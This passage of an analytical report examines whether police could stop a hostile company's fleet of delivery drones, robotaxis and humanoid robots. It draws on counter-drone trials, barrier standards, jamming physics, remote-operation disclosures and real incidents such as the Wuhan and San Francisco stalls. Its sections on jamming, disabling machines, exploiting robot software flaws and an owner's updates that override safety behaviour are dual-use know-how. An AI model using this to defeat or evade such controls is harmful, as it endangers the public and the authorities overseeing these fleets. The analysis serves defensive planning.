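The four best-documented results come from very different tests.

| Tool | Who ran the test | Targets | Result | How the targets flew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone Killer Cartridge (NSWC Crane) | Reported by its developer | Not published | 92% success | Not published |
| Net guns (*Vision-Based Cooperative MAV-Capturing-MAV*) | The system's developers | 17 attempts | 11 caught | A steady circle at 9 mph |
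| Interceptor drone in Latvia (Ruitenberg) | The maker, in front of NATO officials and press | 3 attempts | 2 hits | Simulated attacks |
| Leonidas microwave weapon (Epirus) | The maker, in front of military observers | 61 drones | 61 disabled | Five scenarios, one with 49 drones at once |

None of these tests took place on a crowded street where a miss could kill somebody. The defenders knew that drones were coming and that every one was a target, and they had the right equipment ready. A police officer in a city might have none of these advantages.

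A demonstration measures only how often a tool hits the drones it is fired at. To stop a drone in practice, officers also have to notice it in time, recognise it as hostile, be close enough, and have a safe direction to fire in. Suppose they managed each of these four steps 80% of the time, a made-up figure, and then hit 92% of the drones they fired at. They would stop 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.92 of the drones, or about 38%.

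A demonstration rate is therefore best treated as an upper bound for a city, though not a strict one, because the targets differ too. A large drone on a known route to a known depot may be easier to stop than a small quadcopter on a test range, particularly if police can wait near the depot. Police could also recognise hostile drones more easily if the government had already grounded the company's whole fleet, since any still flying would be breaking the order. But if a company turned hostile without warning, its drones would look the same as they had on ordinary deliveries.

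The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested counter-drone equipment for domestic use. At one event in North Dakota, ten companies demonstrated satellite-navigation jamming, special ammunition, directed-energy weapons and interceptor drones against drones of several sizes. Andy Myers, who managed the project, said that many methods the military uses in a war zone "are not going to be appropriate for us to use domestically", according to HSToday's *DHS S&T Continues Collaboration to Study Effects of Kinetic Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. The article includes no success rates.

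Some companies are trying to make safer ammunition, usually with a shorter range. The maker of one low-collateral shotgun cartridge reported that the cartridge shot down a drone at a Florida event and hit targets effectively at up to 40 yards (C-UAS Hub's *Low-collateral counter-drone ammunition tested at Falcon Peak*). An MK30 at cruising speed would cross that distance in a little over a second.

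### Who has the equipment and training

Soldiers are getting counter-drone weapons faster than police officers are. Reardon reported in *US armed forces exploring small arms-based C-UAS solutions* in January 2026 that, according to a representative of the gunmaker Mossberg, the US Army had ordered 25,000 of the company's pump-action shotguns specifically for counter-drone use, in a contract worth $11.6 million.

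The two figures are hard to reconcile because they imply a price of only $464 per gun. DroneXL (2026) estimated from typical government prices that the money would buy 12,000 to 14,000 guns. Either number would equip only a small part of the Army.

Buying shotguns is easier than preparing troops to hit drones with them. Burgess wrote that airmen mostly learn to handle a shotgun and fire it at static targets on the ground, which does not teach them to aim ahead of a flying drone. He also wrote that most of the military's combat shotguns have no choke, the narrowing at the muzzle that keeps pellets close together at a distance. Units could fix this quickly by changing the barrel or adding a part.

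Burgess recommended clay-pigeon shooting, citing an American general's recollection that his bomber crews tripled or quadrupled their gunnery scores after practising it before the Second World War. This is one man's memory of an informal trial, but it is plausible that such practice helps. Burgess estimated that a new practice range would cost $50,000 to $250,000, so a determined force could fix the shortage fairly cheaply. Training people would still take months, too long to help against a fleet that could do a lot in an afternoon.

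Police are even less prepared than soldiers to stop drones. An American patrol officer normally carries a pistol and often a Taser, and may have a rifle or shotgun in the car. Few have practised shooting at flying targets, and patrol cars don't carry microwave weapons or interceptor drones.

Part of the reason is that federal criminal laws restrict what police may do to a drone, as the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape* noted. Police are also still finding out what to buy. In September 2026 a DHS laboratory invited police and other emergency workers to try counter-drone systems against several drones for a week, so that it could advise departments on products already on the market (DHS, 2026).

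### Stopping a car

Vehicle barriers have a more settled testing system. Under the main American standard, ASTM F2656, a laboratory drives a vehicle of a fixed weight into the barrier at a fixed speed and measures how far the vehicle gets past it. The common M30 class uses a 6,800 kg truck at 30 mph, and the M40 and M50 classes use the same truck at 40 and 50 mph. A barrier gets the top penetration rating, P1, if the front of the truck's cargo bed travels no more than a metre past it.

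The Jaguar I-Pace, on which Waymo built its previous generation of robotaxis, weighs roughly 2,300 kg with its sensors and a passenger. Since 25 mph is 11.2 metres per second and 30 mph is 13.4, the two kinetic energies compare like this:

- the robotaxi at 25 mph has ½ × 2,300 × 11.2², or about 144 kJ;
- the test truck at 30 mph has ½ × 6,800 × 13.4², or about 612 kJ.

The robotaxi has less than a quarter of the energy that an M30 barrier has absorbed in testing. It would need to reach about 52 mph to match the test truck's energy. A Tesla Cybercab is lighter, and an empty one at 25 mph has about 88 kJ.

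The height of impact matters as well as the energy, because a car's bumper is lower than a truck's and may strike a different part of the barrier. The standard therefore has separate classes for smaller vehicles, including a 2,300 kg pickup at 40 mph or more. Another standard, for posts that protect shopfronts and pavements, uses a vehicle of about the same weight at up to 30 mph, which is similar to a robotaxi driving in a city.

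A properly rated barrier should stop a robotaxi at city speeds, but it protects only the place behind it, and most streets don't have one.

Police can carry tyre-deflation devices to a point ahead of a moving car. Most are strips of hollow spikes that stick in the tyres and let the air out over several seconds, which makes a sudden loss of control less likely. The car can still roll on flat tyres for a while, and laying the strip in front of it is dangerous for the officer.

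Police chases are a poor guide to how a robotaxi would respond to flat tyres, because a human driver may give up. A robotaxi running its standard software would probably stop once it detected the damage, but one with new software might keep going slowly until its wheels or motor failed.

The effect of capture nets is more certain. One type lies across the road and wraps around a car's front wheels, while another, mounted on the front of a pursuing police car, catches a rear wheel. Both stop the wheels turning, so they should work much the same whether a person or a computer is driving.

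These tools support the sceptic's case when a car is a threat because it is moving. They are less useful if the owner wants to block a road, because a robotaxi with flat tyres or a net around its axle is harder to move than one that still rolls. Officers who used these tools in the wrong place would help the owner block the road.

### Weapons and humanoid robots

A single 9 mm pistol bullet is unlikely to knock over a 35 kg humanoid robot such as the Unitree G1. A typical bullet of this kind weighs about 8 grams and travels at roughly 360 metres per second, so if it lodged in the robot, it would change the robot's speed by only about 0.08 metres per second. This is an estimate from basic physics, because barrier ratings and drone trials are of little use for judging humanoids, and a maker's video of a robot recovering from a kick doesn't show how it would respond to a bullet.

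To stop a humanoid robot, a bullet would have to break a part the robot needs, such as a leg motor, the battery or the computer. Since the robot has no armour, a few hits might well do this, but one hit to an arm or an outer panel might not.

A shove would be more likely than the bullet to topple the robot. If an 80 kg officer ran into it at 3 metres per second and the two moved on together, the robot would gain about 2 metres per second, or 25 times as much as from the bullet.

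Some ordinary police weapons would be little help against robots. A Taser makes muscles contract, and pepper spray irritates the eyes and airways. A robot has no muscles or airways, although the spray might smear its cameras. An officer facing a humanoid might therefore have to go straight from giving orders to grappling or shooting, and shooting would endanger anyone behind the robot.

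## What is known about control links, routing and software changes

Guns, nets and barriers work only if someone can get them close to the machine. Under the sceptic's fourth premise, on command links, it would be easier to cut the machine off from the company that runs it. How well that works depends on what the machine needs the link for.

### How jamming works

A radio receiver can decode a signal only if that signal is strong enough relative to everything else on the same channel. A jammer adds noise to the channel until the receiver can no longer decode the signal.

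The closer a jammer is to a drone, the less power it needs. Radio signals spread out as they travel, so in open air their strength falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a drone is 2 km from its company's transmitter and 200 metres from a jammer of equal power. The jammer is ten times closer, so its signal is 100 times as strong when it reaches the drone. A jammer with one-hundredth of the transmitter's power would match the transmitter's signal strength at the drone.

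The same rule limits what one jammer can do, because its signal also fades quickly with distance. A fleet spread across a city would need many jammers, and buildings would shield some of the machines. Many drones and robotaxis also use mobile networks. The nearest mast may be only a few hundred metres away, so the jammer loses much of its advantage. Jamming a mobile network would also cut off everyone else's phones, including emergency calls.

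A government might do better to ask the mobile operators to disconnect the company's devices. If the operators agreed and the machines had no other link, this could cut off the whole fleet at once without affecting other customers.

Satellite navigation is easier to jam. The satellites are about 20,000 km up, so their signals arrive faint, and a weak transmitter on the ground can drown them out. A machine that loses satellite navigation may still receive orders, but it may not know where it is.

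### Delivery drones

The best evidence on drones comes from the FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for the Hummingbird, a 15 lb Wing delivery drone. One pilot may oversee up to 20 of them. Nobody could steer that many by hand, so the drones have to fly themselves, and the pilot uses the link to monitor them and intervene. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for the MK27-2, an older Amazon drone, allowed the same number per pilot.

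If the link fails, the Hummingbird must "automatically and immediately execute a safe predetermined flight, loiter, landing, or termination". Termination means deliberately ending the flight, even if that brings the aircraft down. Wing chooses the response in advance and records it in the flight manual, so a police force with a copy would know what to expect from a drone running its standard software.

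The FAA also requires that when a drone's link is too weak, either its design prevent takeoff or the operating rules forbid it. Jamming near a base might therefore keep a law-abiding company's drones on the ground, which would be much easier than chasing them. If Wing relied on an operating rule instead of a technical lock, a hostile owner could ignore the rule.

The FAA requires Wing to show by test that a probable failure of satellite positioning will not cause its drone to go out of control or leave its permitted area, but it does not require the drone to finish its delivery. Jamming satellite navigation would probably end most deliveries even if every aircraft landed safely, because a drone that has lost its position would struggle to find a particular garden.

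These design requirements don't show how a real fleet would behave if someone jammed dozens of aircraft at once. The Air Line Pilots Association told the FAA that drones had flown away uncontrolled after losing their control links. The union wanted manufacturers to list every action a drone might take after losing contact. The FAA replied that its general wording was enough and that it would settle the details with the company.

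Less is public about the newer aircraft from Amazon and Zipline. The FAA's *Environmental Assessment for Drone Package Delivery in Texas* (2026) describes Amazon's MK30 following a predefined route to the customer and back. It lands only at its base, except in "safe contingent landings", which suggests that it can land elsewhere on its own in an emergency. The FAA's decision on Zipline's Dallas flights covers noise and wildlife but not lost control links.

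On this evidence, jamming the control link should make a delivery drone with standard software of little use to its owner. An owner who replaced the software could have the drone continue to its destination without a link. Jamming satellite navigation would then be more useful, unless the drone could also navigate by camera.

### Robotaxis and driverless trucks

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff could do. The table gives four of the answers, including one from Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks.

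| Company | What remote staff do | Can they drive the vehicle? | What the vehicle can do without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest paths | No, but they can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph | Drive on until it finds a place to pull over |
| Tesla | Advise the car, or change its path or destination | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Drive normally, though Tesla did not describe a lost link |
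| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | No | Drive and pull over |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | No | Pull off the road safely |

These accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in making their vehicles sound independent, but the staffing figures support them. Waymo said in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The staff and fleet numbers are probably out of date, because Waymo was running or launching in 15 US cities by August, up from six in February, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

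Delay is another reason to think that people are not driving the cars. Waymo reported a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A remote driver would have to receive the car's pictures and then send a command back, which doubles the delay. At 30 mph, the car would travel 4 metres in that time with a driver in the United States and nearly 7 metres with a driver overseas, not counting the driver's reaction time.

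An owner would need 3,000 drivers to steer 3,000 cars by remote control. A large robotaxi fleet can therefore do only what its onboard software can do. Since its cars have no remote drivers, jamming won't stop them by cutting off remote control.

It is less clear how well the cars cope without advice. All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on their replies from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo wrote that its cars settle the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers, but it kept the underlying numbers confidential.

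A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 gave some idea of what happens when many cars need help at once. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights that day. The cars can treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but some asked a person to confirm, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

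If all 43 cars for each staff member asked a question at once, and each answer took 20 seconds, the last car would wait about 14 minutes. The 20 seconds is a guess, because Waymo said only that a typical exchange lasts seconds.

A confrontation with the police would also involve many unusual situations, such as closed roads, officers waving and vehicles parked across lanes, so robotaxis running their standard software might request help much more often than on a normal day. The link may therefore matter more in a confrontation than the companies' letters suggest.

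### Humanoids

A humanoid has to keep its balance by itself because instructions sent over a network would arrive too late. But people have often controlled its other actions remotely. When 1X began taking orders for NEO in October 2025, it offered to have an employee guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned. A Wall Street Journal reporter who visited the company that month saw NEO do household tasks only when a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it. People also remotely assisted Tesla's Optimus robots as they mingled with guests at a company event in October 2024.

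These examples are one to two years old, and robots' skills have improved quickly since then. Companies also use remote operators to collect training data, so a robot that a person is steering may be able to do the task alone. Still, jamming would probably affect humanoids more than the other machines considered here, because a humanoid that loses contact with its operator could at best do what it has learned to do alone.

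Remote steering also limits the size of a fleet. A company that needed one operator per robot would have to recruit as many people as a small police force, with the same risk that one of them would report the plan. Robots that could work alone would need neither operators nor a constant link.

### Cutting off the owner

Even when its machines drive or fly themselves, a company needs a network link to direct them as a fleet. Without one, it can't tell its cars that police have closed a bridge, send more of them to a particular street or view their camera feeds. The machines may complete the last order they received, but they can't coordinate a response to what the police do next.

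How much jamming hurts the owner depends on the task. Blocking a road may take only one order, which the owner could give before the jamming started. Watching police movements needs a link that works throughout. Holding a place or wasting officers' time would fall in between, because the owner would want to replace machines as the police removed them.

A fleet can also stop because of a fault in its own network. At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan in March 2026, and a recorded message inside one car gave a "network issue" as the cause. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) quoted Zhu Xichan, a Tongji University professor who thought that the cars had probably lost contact with the company's servers and that their driving software had not failed. The police said only that they suspected a system failure, so the cause remains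 uncertain.

If Zhu was right, cars that steered themselves still depended on a central system to keep moving. That supports the sceptic's case, since police might be able to stop a whole fleet by disabling one data centre or connection. But many of the cars stopped in traffic lanes, which would suit an owner who wanted to block the roads.

Cutting the link also removes the easiest way to move the cars. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can electronically declare an area off limits to driverless vehicles, and the company then has two minutes to tell its cars to leave. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo ordered its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

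Both methods need a working link and a cooperative company. Police would therefore want to keep the link open while the owner is obeying orders, and cut it only once they are fairly sure the owner is not. This may be hard to judge in the first hour, when a hostile owner could blame a software fault.

### Routes and return points

The fifth premise is that a defender can predict where the machines will go. For delivery drones, much of this information is public. The FAA has published the exact locations of all 22 planned Amazon drone bases in Texas. Each will be beside a warehouse and have its own landing pads, battery store and control station. Amazon's MK30 drone will usually cruise at between 180 and 377 feet, then descend and drop its parcel from about 13 feet.

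The bases are the best places to wait for drones, because every drone has to pass close to its base twice on each delivery, wherever the customer lives. Amazon plans up to 1,000 deliveries a day from each base between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., or just over one departure a minute and about as many returns.

Drones are much harder to catch farther from their launch sites. Zipline's planning software varies their flight paths to spread the noise, according to the FAA. Zipline can make up to 400 deliveries a day from each of its Dallas-area sites, which means up to 800 flights in and out.

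If the site's 800 daily flights spread evenly in all directions and all go more than a mile, about 16 drones a day would come within range of an officer standing a mile away with a shotgun that reaches 100 metres. The circle one mile out is about 10,100 metres around, and the officer covers 200 metres of it, or 2%. An officer beside the site would see all 800.

An owner could make the routes less predictable with new software, but could not easily move the bases. Delivery drones fly for minutes before they need to charge, and the chargers are at fixed addresses. Police who occupied the bases would seize most of the fleet within the hour, because the drones would either be there already or soon return. The police would need enough officers to cover many sites, since Amazon would have 22 in Texas alone and Zipline may have up to 75 around Dallas.

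Robotaxis are less predictable from hour to hour because passengers choose the destinations. They normally stay within a service area that the company has mapped in detail and shows to customers in its app. Defenders can use that boundary to tell which districts are at risk, and if they know the depots, they know where the cars charge. But a robotaxi can run for most of a day on one charge, so closing its depot would take far longer to have an effect than closing a drone base.

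The California DMV can also restrict where a company's driverless cars go, how fast they drive and how many it runs. The local news site Focal News reported in November 2026 that the state had barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several safety incidents. A company that wants to keep its permit has to obey such an order, but one that had already decided to defy the state would lose little by ignoring it.

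Humanoids have no public routes. Most work inside a single building, and a robot that walks for two hours on a battery can't get far, so a large group would have to travel by van or truck. Police could look for the vehicles, which might be easier to find than the robots.

### What an owner's update could change

Companies often change how their machines behave. Within three days of the San Francisco power cut, Waymo announced that it was sending its whole fleet an update so that cars would cross junctions with dead lights "more decisively". Waymo did this to reduce congestion, but the update shows that a company can adjust how cautious all its cars are at once, without touching the hardware.

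An owner could use the same process to change a machine's destinations, speed limits, service area and how long it waits behind an obstacle. The owner could also change most of the behaviour that makes these machines easy for police to deal with, such as pulling over after losing contact.

Waymo, Zoox and Aurora told Markey that their vehicles reject unsafe suggestions from remote staff, and Aurora added that nobody inside or outside the company could steer its trucks remotely. Refusal rules protect the public from a careless employee or a hacker who gets into the advice system. Like RAND's proposed controls on updates, they do little against a hostile owner, who could change the software that enforces them.

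The rules already in the cars' software can also fail. A Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it wrong information, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cited the case as a reason to doubt that the cars always reject bad advice. It was a single error, but it happened with the standard software, so an owner might be able to make a fleet drive illegally in some cases without a software update.

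New software would leave a machine's payload, armour and battery size unchanged. It could push the machine closer to its physical limits, for example by using up a battery reserve, but this would usually increase the risk of a crash.

Skills are harder to classify, because a company can't switch on an ability that its robot has never learned. A robotaxi outside its mapped area might drive badly or stay put, and there is no reason to expect a humanoid that can fold laundry to be good at holding a door shut against a person. The company would first have to collect data or build simulations, then train and test the new behaviour. After that, it could send the skill to every robot in one update.

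The machines' lack of training therefore limits what an owner can do this week more than what the owner could do next year. Preparing them might also reveal the plan, because engineers would have to build the training and might wonder what it was for. The FAA also requires Wing to test any software that could affect safe flight and to track every change to it, which leaves a record. These steps would give staff and regulators more chances to notice, though they would not physically stop an owner.

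### Outsiders and foreign states

People other than the owner may be able to change a robot's software. Early in 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre described an undocumented remote-access service on one of Unitree's robot dogs. In September they published a flaw that also affected the company's G1 humanoid. Someone within wireless range could take full control of a robot, and the attack could then spread to others nearby.

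Unitree said that month that it had fixed most of the problems. But the flaw matters because every unpatched robot of the same model had it, which is what worried Vermeer and colleagues when they imagined an attacker taking over many robots together. Another company, Alias Robotics, reported that month that the G1 regularly sent data to servers in China without telling its user.

Robot makers often build on shared open-source code, which can spread a flaw across companies. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, cited a survey in which most users of ROS, a widely used set of robot software, said they didn't invest enough in security. They also cited an attempt by unknown people to hide a back door in a small program that comes with many versions of Linux. They suggested technical safeguards such as geofencing, which keeps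 a machine inside set boundaries, and protection against tampering.

Police or soldiers might exploit such flaws to stop a hostile fleet, but they shouldn't rely on it. They would need to know of a flaw in the version the fleet was running and have a tested way to exploit it. The owner could fix the flaw with an ordinary update, and a company planning to defy the state would have good reason to look for flaws first.

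A foreign government may be better placed than the local police to take control of the robots. If it can put pressure on their maker, and the maker can update robots it has already sold, the government would not need to hack into them. Waymo told Markey that it strongly supports a US Department of Commerce rule on connected vehicles, which restricts foreign hardware and software because of this risk. A delivery company that bought its humanoids abroad might lose control of them even if it is loyal to its own government.

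## What has happened when robotaxis and ground robots met crowds and police

Robotaxis have carried passengers in American and Chinese cities for several years, and have encountered crowds, vandals, firefighters and police. These incidents are good evidence of how easily people can damage the cars and how badly the cars can block a street by accident. They are weaker evidence of what a hostile owner could do with the cars because, as far as anyone has reported, the cars were running their makers' normal software and no company directed its fleet against the police.

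### Crowds and vandals

On 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded an empty Waymo robotaxi. People broke its windows, one using a skateboard, and set off fireworks inside, which burned the car out. Mollman (2024) reports in *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* that firefighters were told that about ten people took part. Nobody was hurt.

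Something similar happened on a larger scale in Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests against federal immigration raids. Mathews (2025) reported in *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* that people damaged at least six Waymos and set fire to several of them. The passengers had already got out. Waymo then temporarily disabled its cars' ability to drive into downtown, according to 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood* (2025), but kept running in the rest of the city.

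An unarmed crowd had therefore pushed a fleet out of a city centre by destroying a few cars. Analysts estimate that each car costs $150,000 to $200,000, so losing six would cost about $1 million. A taxi company has no reason to keep losing cars at that rate, but a hostile owner might accept the loss.

Burning the cars did not clear the street either. The police told people to stay away because burning lithium-ion batteries give off toxic gases, and Waymo had to arrange with the police when it could collect the wrecks.

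In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped robotaxis without damaging them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged this in a video that July, shortly before the state voted on letting the companies expand. The cars stop because their software doesn't let them drive with an object there, so this weakness might disappear if an owner replaced the software.

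The same caution leaves a robotaxi helpless against one or two attackers. In May 2026, two vandals attacked a Waymo in San Francisco's Marina district for about ten minutes while a passenger sat in the front seat. He couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026). A human taxi driver would probably have driven off. Two months later, a lone man attacked a Waymo in East Hollywood, and police arrested him (MyNewsLA, *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo*, 2026).

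These cases are a biased sample, because the news covers burning robotaxis but not those that drive through a crowd unharmed. They show that a few people can stop or destroy a robotaxi, but not how often an attempt succeeds. That may be enough for the sceptic's argument, since police officers could do anything these people did.

### A police robot that a suspect shot

In the best-known shooting of a ground robot, a man with a rifle shot a police robot in Barnstable, Massachusetts, in March 2024. He had barricaded himself in a house, and the state police sent in Roscoe, a four-legged Spot robot made by Boston Dynamics. By the police's account, he knocked it over, and when it got up and followed him he shot it three times, which cut its communications. The officers then used tear gas and arrested him.

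Three rifle rounds at close range were enough to stop Roscoe, an unarmoured robot. One shooting can't show whether three is typical, or how well a larger humanoid would hold up. By then Roscoe had already done its job, finding the man without an officer having to walk into the house. A robot sent only to find someone can be useful even if it doesn't come back.

### Companies that help the police

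Waymo has so far sided with the police. On 6 July 2026 its staff saw on a cabin camera that two passengers in San Mateo, California, seemed to be drunk and firing a gun out of the window. They called the police and stopped the car in a shopping centre car park. KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026) reports that they told the passengers the car had a fault. About six officers surrounded the car and ordered the pair out. Ars Technica's *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys* (2026) reports that the passengers were teenagers shooting gel beads from a toy gun.

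The police managed this easily because Waymo, as the car's owner, could see inside it, choose where it stopped and mislead the people in it. To stop the same car against Waymo's wishes, officers would need the barriers, nets and spikes that work on any car.

Waymo told 404 Media that it gives police its cars' footage only after a valid legal request, usually a warrant, subpoena or court order, and that it narrows or contests requests it considers too broad. This is a reasonable way to protect privacy, but in the first hours of a dispute, the company would have footage from hundreds of cameras on the streets that the police would have to request.

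American law has been slow to deal with driverless cars. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, near San Francisco, pulled over a Waymo after an illegal U-turn. They had no driver to ticket, and reported that their citation books had no box for "robot" (Newsday (2025)).

California has closed that gap. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has been able to issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) allows the officer to tell the car's remote operator about the notice. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech.

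Other parts of the new rules deal with emergencies:

- Companies must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds.
- They must give emergency crews access to a manual override, and explain how to remove a car from the road.
- If their cars enter or stay in an emergency no-go zone, the California DMV may restrict or suspend their permits.

Like the no-go zones, most of these rules work only if the company cooperates, but an officer can use the manual override without the owner's help. Emergency crews have already switched off and moved Waymo cars by hand. The override may not work as well if the owner has replaced the software, unless it is a physical switch that the software can't ignore.

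Cities have even less control over driverless cars. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) noted that the state regulates them and that the mayor has little authority over them. In July 2026 a San Francisco supervisor was working on a fee for companies whose cars get in the way of an emergency response.

The rules have not stopped the cars from making mistakes around police. In November 2026, a bystander in San Francisco filmed a Waymo trying to get round police cars during a traffic break, in which officers slow or hold the traffic behind them (Woodard 2026, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*). A few moving patrol cars signal drivers to stay back more than they physically block the road, and this car seems to have missed the signal.

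### Blocked fire engines

Well before the mass stalls, San Francisco's transport and fire officials had reported dozens of cases of robotaxis stopping and blocking traffic. These reports came in the months before California let Waymo and its rival Cruise expand in August 2023 (Fortune (2025)).

San Francisco's fire department now has 31 internal reports about driverless cars, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Mariano Elias, speaking for the department, described fire engines ending up "nose to nose with a Waymo". The car recognises the siren and stops. Stopping makes sense on a wide road, where the engine can go round, but on a narrow street the car blocks the way. Crews can scan a code on the car to report it, but this works only some of the time.

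Thirty-one reports over several years is not many in a city with hundreds of robotaxis, although officers may not write up every delay. But in July 2026 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to the developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, including by driving into active emergency scenes.

### Three mass stalls

Robotaxis have caused far more obstruction when many of them stopped at once. The best figures are for the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, and come from Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator and from the city's transport authority, SFCTA. Reuters (2026) and a Chinese article, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), give estimates for the outage in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. KQED and ABC7 San Francisco covered the stall in San Francisco on 4 July 2026.

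| Stall | Vehicles that stopped | How long | How the road was cleared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco, December 2025 | 1,593 stops among 829 cars | At least two minutes each; Waymo withheld the longest times | Over 96% drove on; people retrieved the rest |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | Between 80 and somewhat over 100 cars | Up to about two hours for some riders | Traffic police rescued riders, in one case with a company driver |
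| San Francisco, July 2026 | More than 30 in one parking area, and dozens in all | Hours | Tow trucks removed cars with flat batteries |

The December figure of over 1,500 is the number of stops, although SFCTA described it as the number of robotaxis that stalled. Only 829 Waymos drove through the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so each stopped about twice on average. Waymo pointed out that some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion.

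SFCTA counted at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand. This is consistent with Waymo's figure, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593. Even if each case involved a different car, about 92% of the cars did not need to be retrieved.

A few badly placed cars did the most harm. SFCTA found that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

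The first traffic lights failed at about noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power. A backlog of questions for remote staff began to build at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. The power cut also took down mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

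City officials struggled to reach Waymo while this was happening. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a March 2026 hearing that they called the company's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the hearing that city workers had to move many of the cars. Waymo knew of only two that emergency crews had moved. Both sides had reasons to count in their own favour, and neither published a full list.

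After the power cut, Waymo updated its software to deal with blackouts, but the next large stall was caused by crowds and traffic. On 4 July 2026, Waymos stopped in traffic lanes and in the only parking area for the Golden Gate Bridge fireworks. Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, said the cars travel in a line, and if the first doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights".

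Several of the Waymo cars ran out of battery and blocked traffic until a tow truck came. Waymo was probably not the only cause of the jam, since a fireworks crowd can fill those roads by itself. Uber, which competes with Waymo for riders, quickly blamed Waymo.

The Wuhan outage was quicker and looked more like a fleet-wide failure. Apollo Go cars stopped in the lanes of ring roads and elevated roads on a Tuesday evening, and other drivers rear-ended some of them. One passenger boarded at about 8:30 p.m., and her car stopped on an elevated road soon afterwards. Company help never came, and she waited an hour and a half until passing traffic police rescued her (City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). None of the accounts gives the time the last car left the road.

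The 凤凰网 article, like Zhu Xichan, attributed the stoppage to a lost connection to the company's servers, and it added that the cars had stopped in place as a precaution. Apollo Go had still not explained the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

The stalls in Wuhan and San Francisco were accidental. In Wuhan, a city of more than 13 million people, about 100 stalled cars disrupted major roads, even though the company had not chosen where they would stop. A hostile owner could choose the locations, so a planned stall may cause more disruption. However, police would have strong reason to tow the cars immediately in a planned stall, whereas in both cities the company itself wanted its cars off the road.

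The authorities had much more success once they had time. Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan the day after the outage, and in July most of its cars there were still under covers in remote car parks. Service resumed in August in three outlying districts. China also suspended new permits for driverless cars nationwide (Bloomberg, *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026) and started granting them again in July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026). In the United States, Cruise grounded its whole fleet in 2023 after California suspended its permits over a crash in which one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. The companies in both countries complied, and refusing would have put their businesses at risk.

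The new Chinese safety standard may also make stalls like Wuhan's rarer. The version its drafters completed in June requires a car that loses its connection to respond sensibly on its own. This would help the public in an accident and make jamming a less reliable way to stop a fleet.

### The truck blockade in Ottawa

The closest precedent for a deliberate blockade is the 2022 trucker protest in Ottawa, Canada's capital, though every truck there had a human driver. In late January, truckers and their supporters drove into the city to protest against vaccine rules and other pandemic restrictions. They parked in the streets around parliament and stayed for about three weeks. In early February, police counted 418 heavy trucks in the core of the protest. The trucks had no mounted weapons and mostly stayed parked while their drivers sounded the horns.

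Towing was one of the main delays. A lorry's tractor unit weighs around eight tonnes and needs a heavy tow truck. Many operators refused to help, some because truckers were their customers and some because they feared retaliation. A robotaxi weighs a quarter as much, so an ordinary tow truck could take it, and there would be no angry driver present. Police could probably find willing operators within hours. They would still need a great many, and the owner could send more cars to replace those removed.

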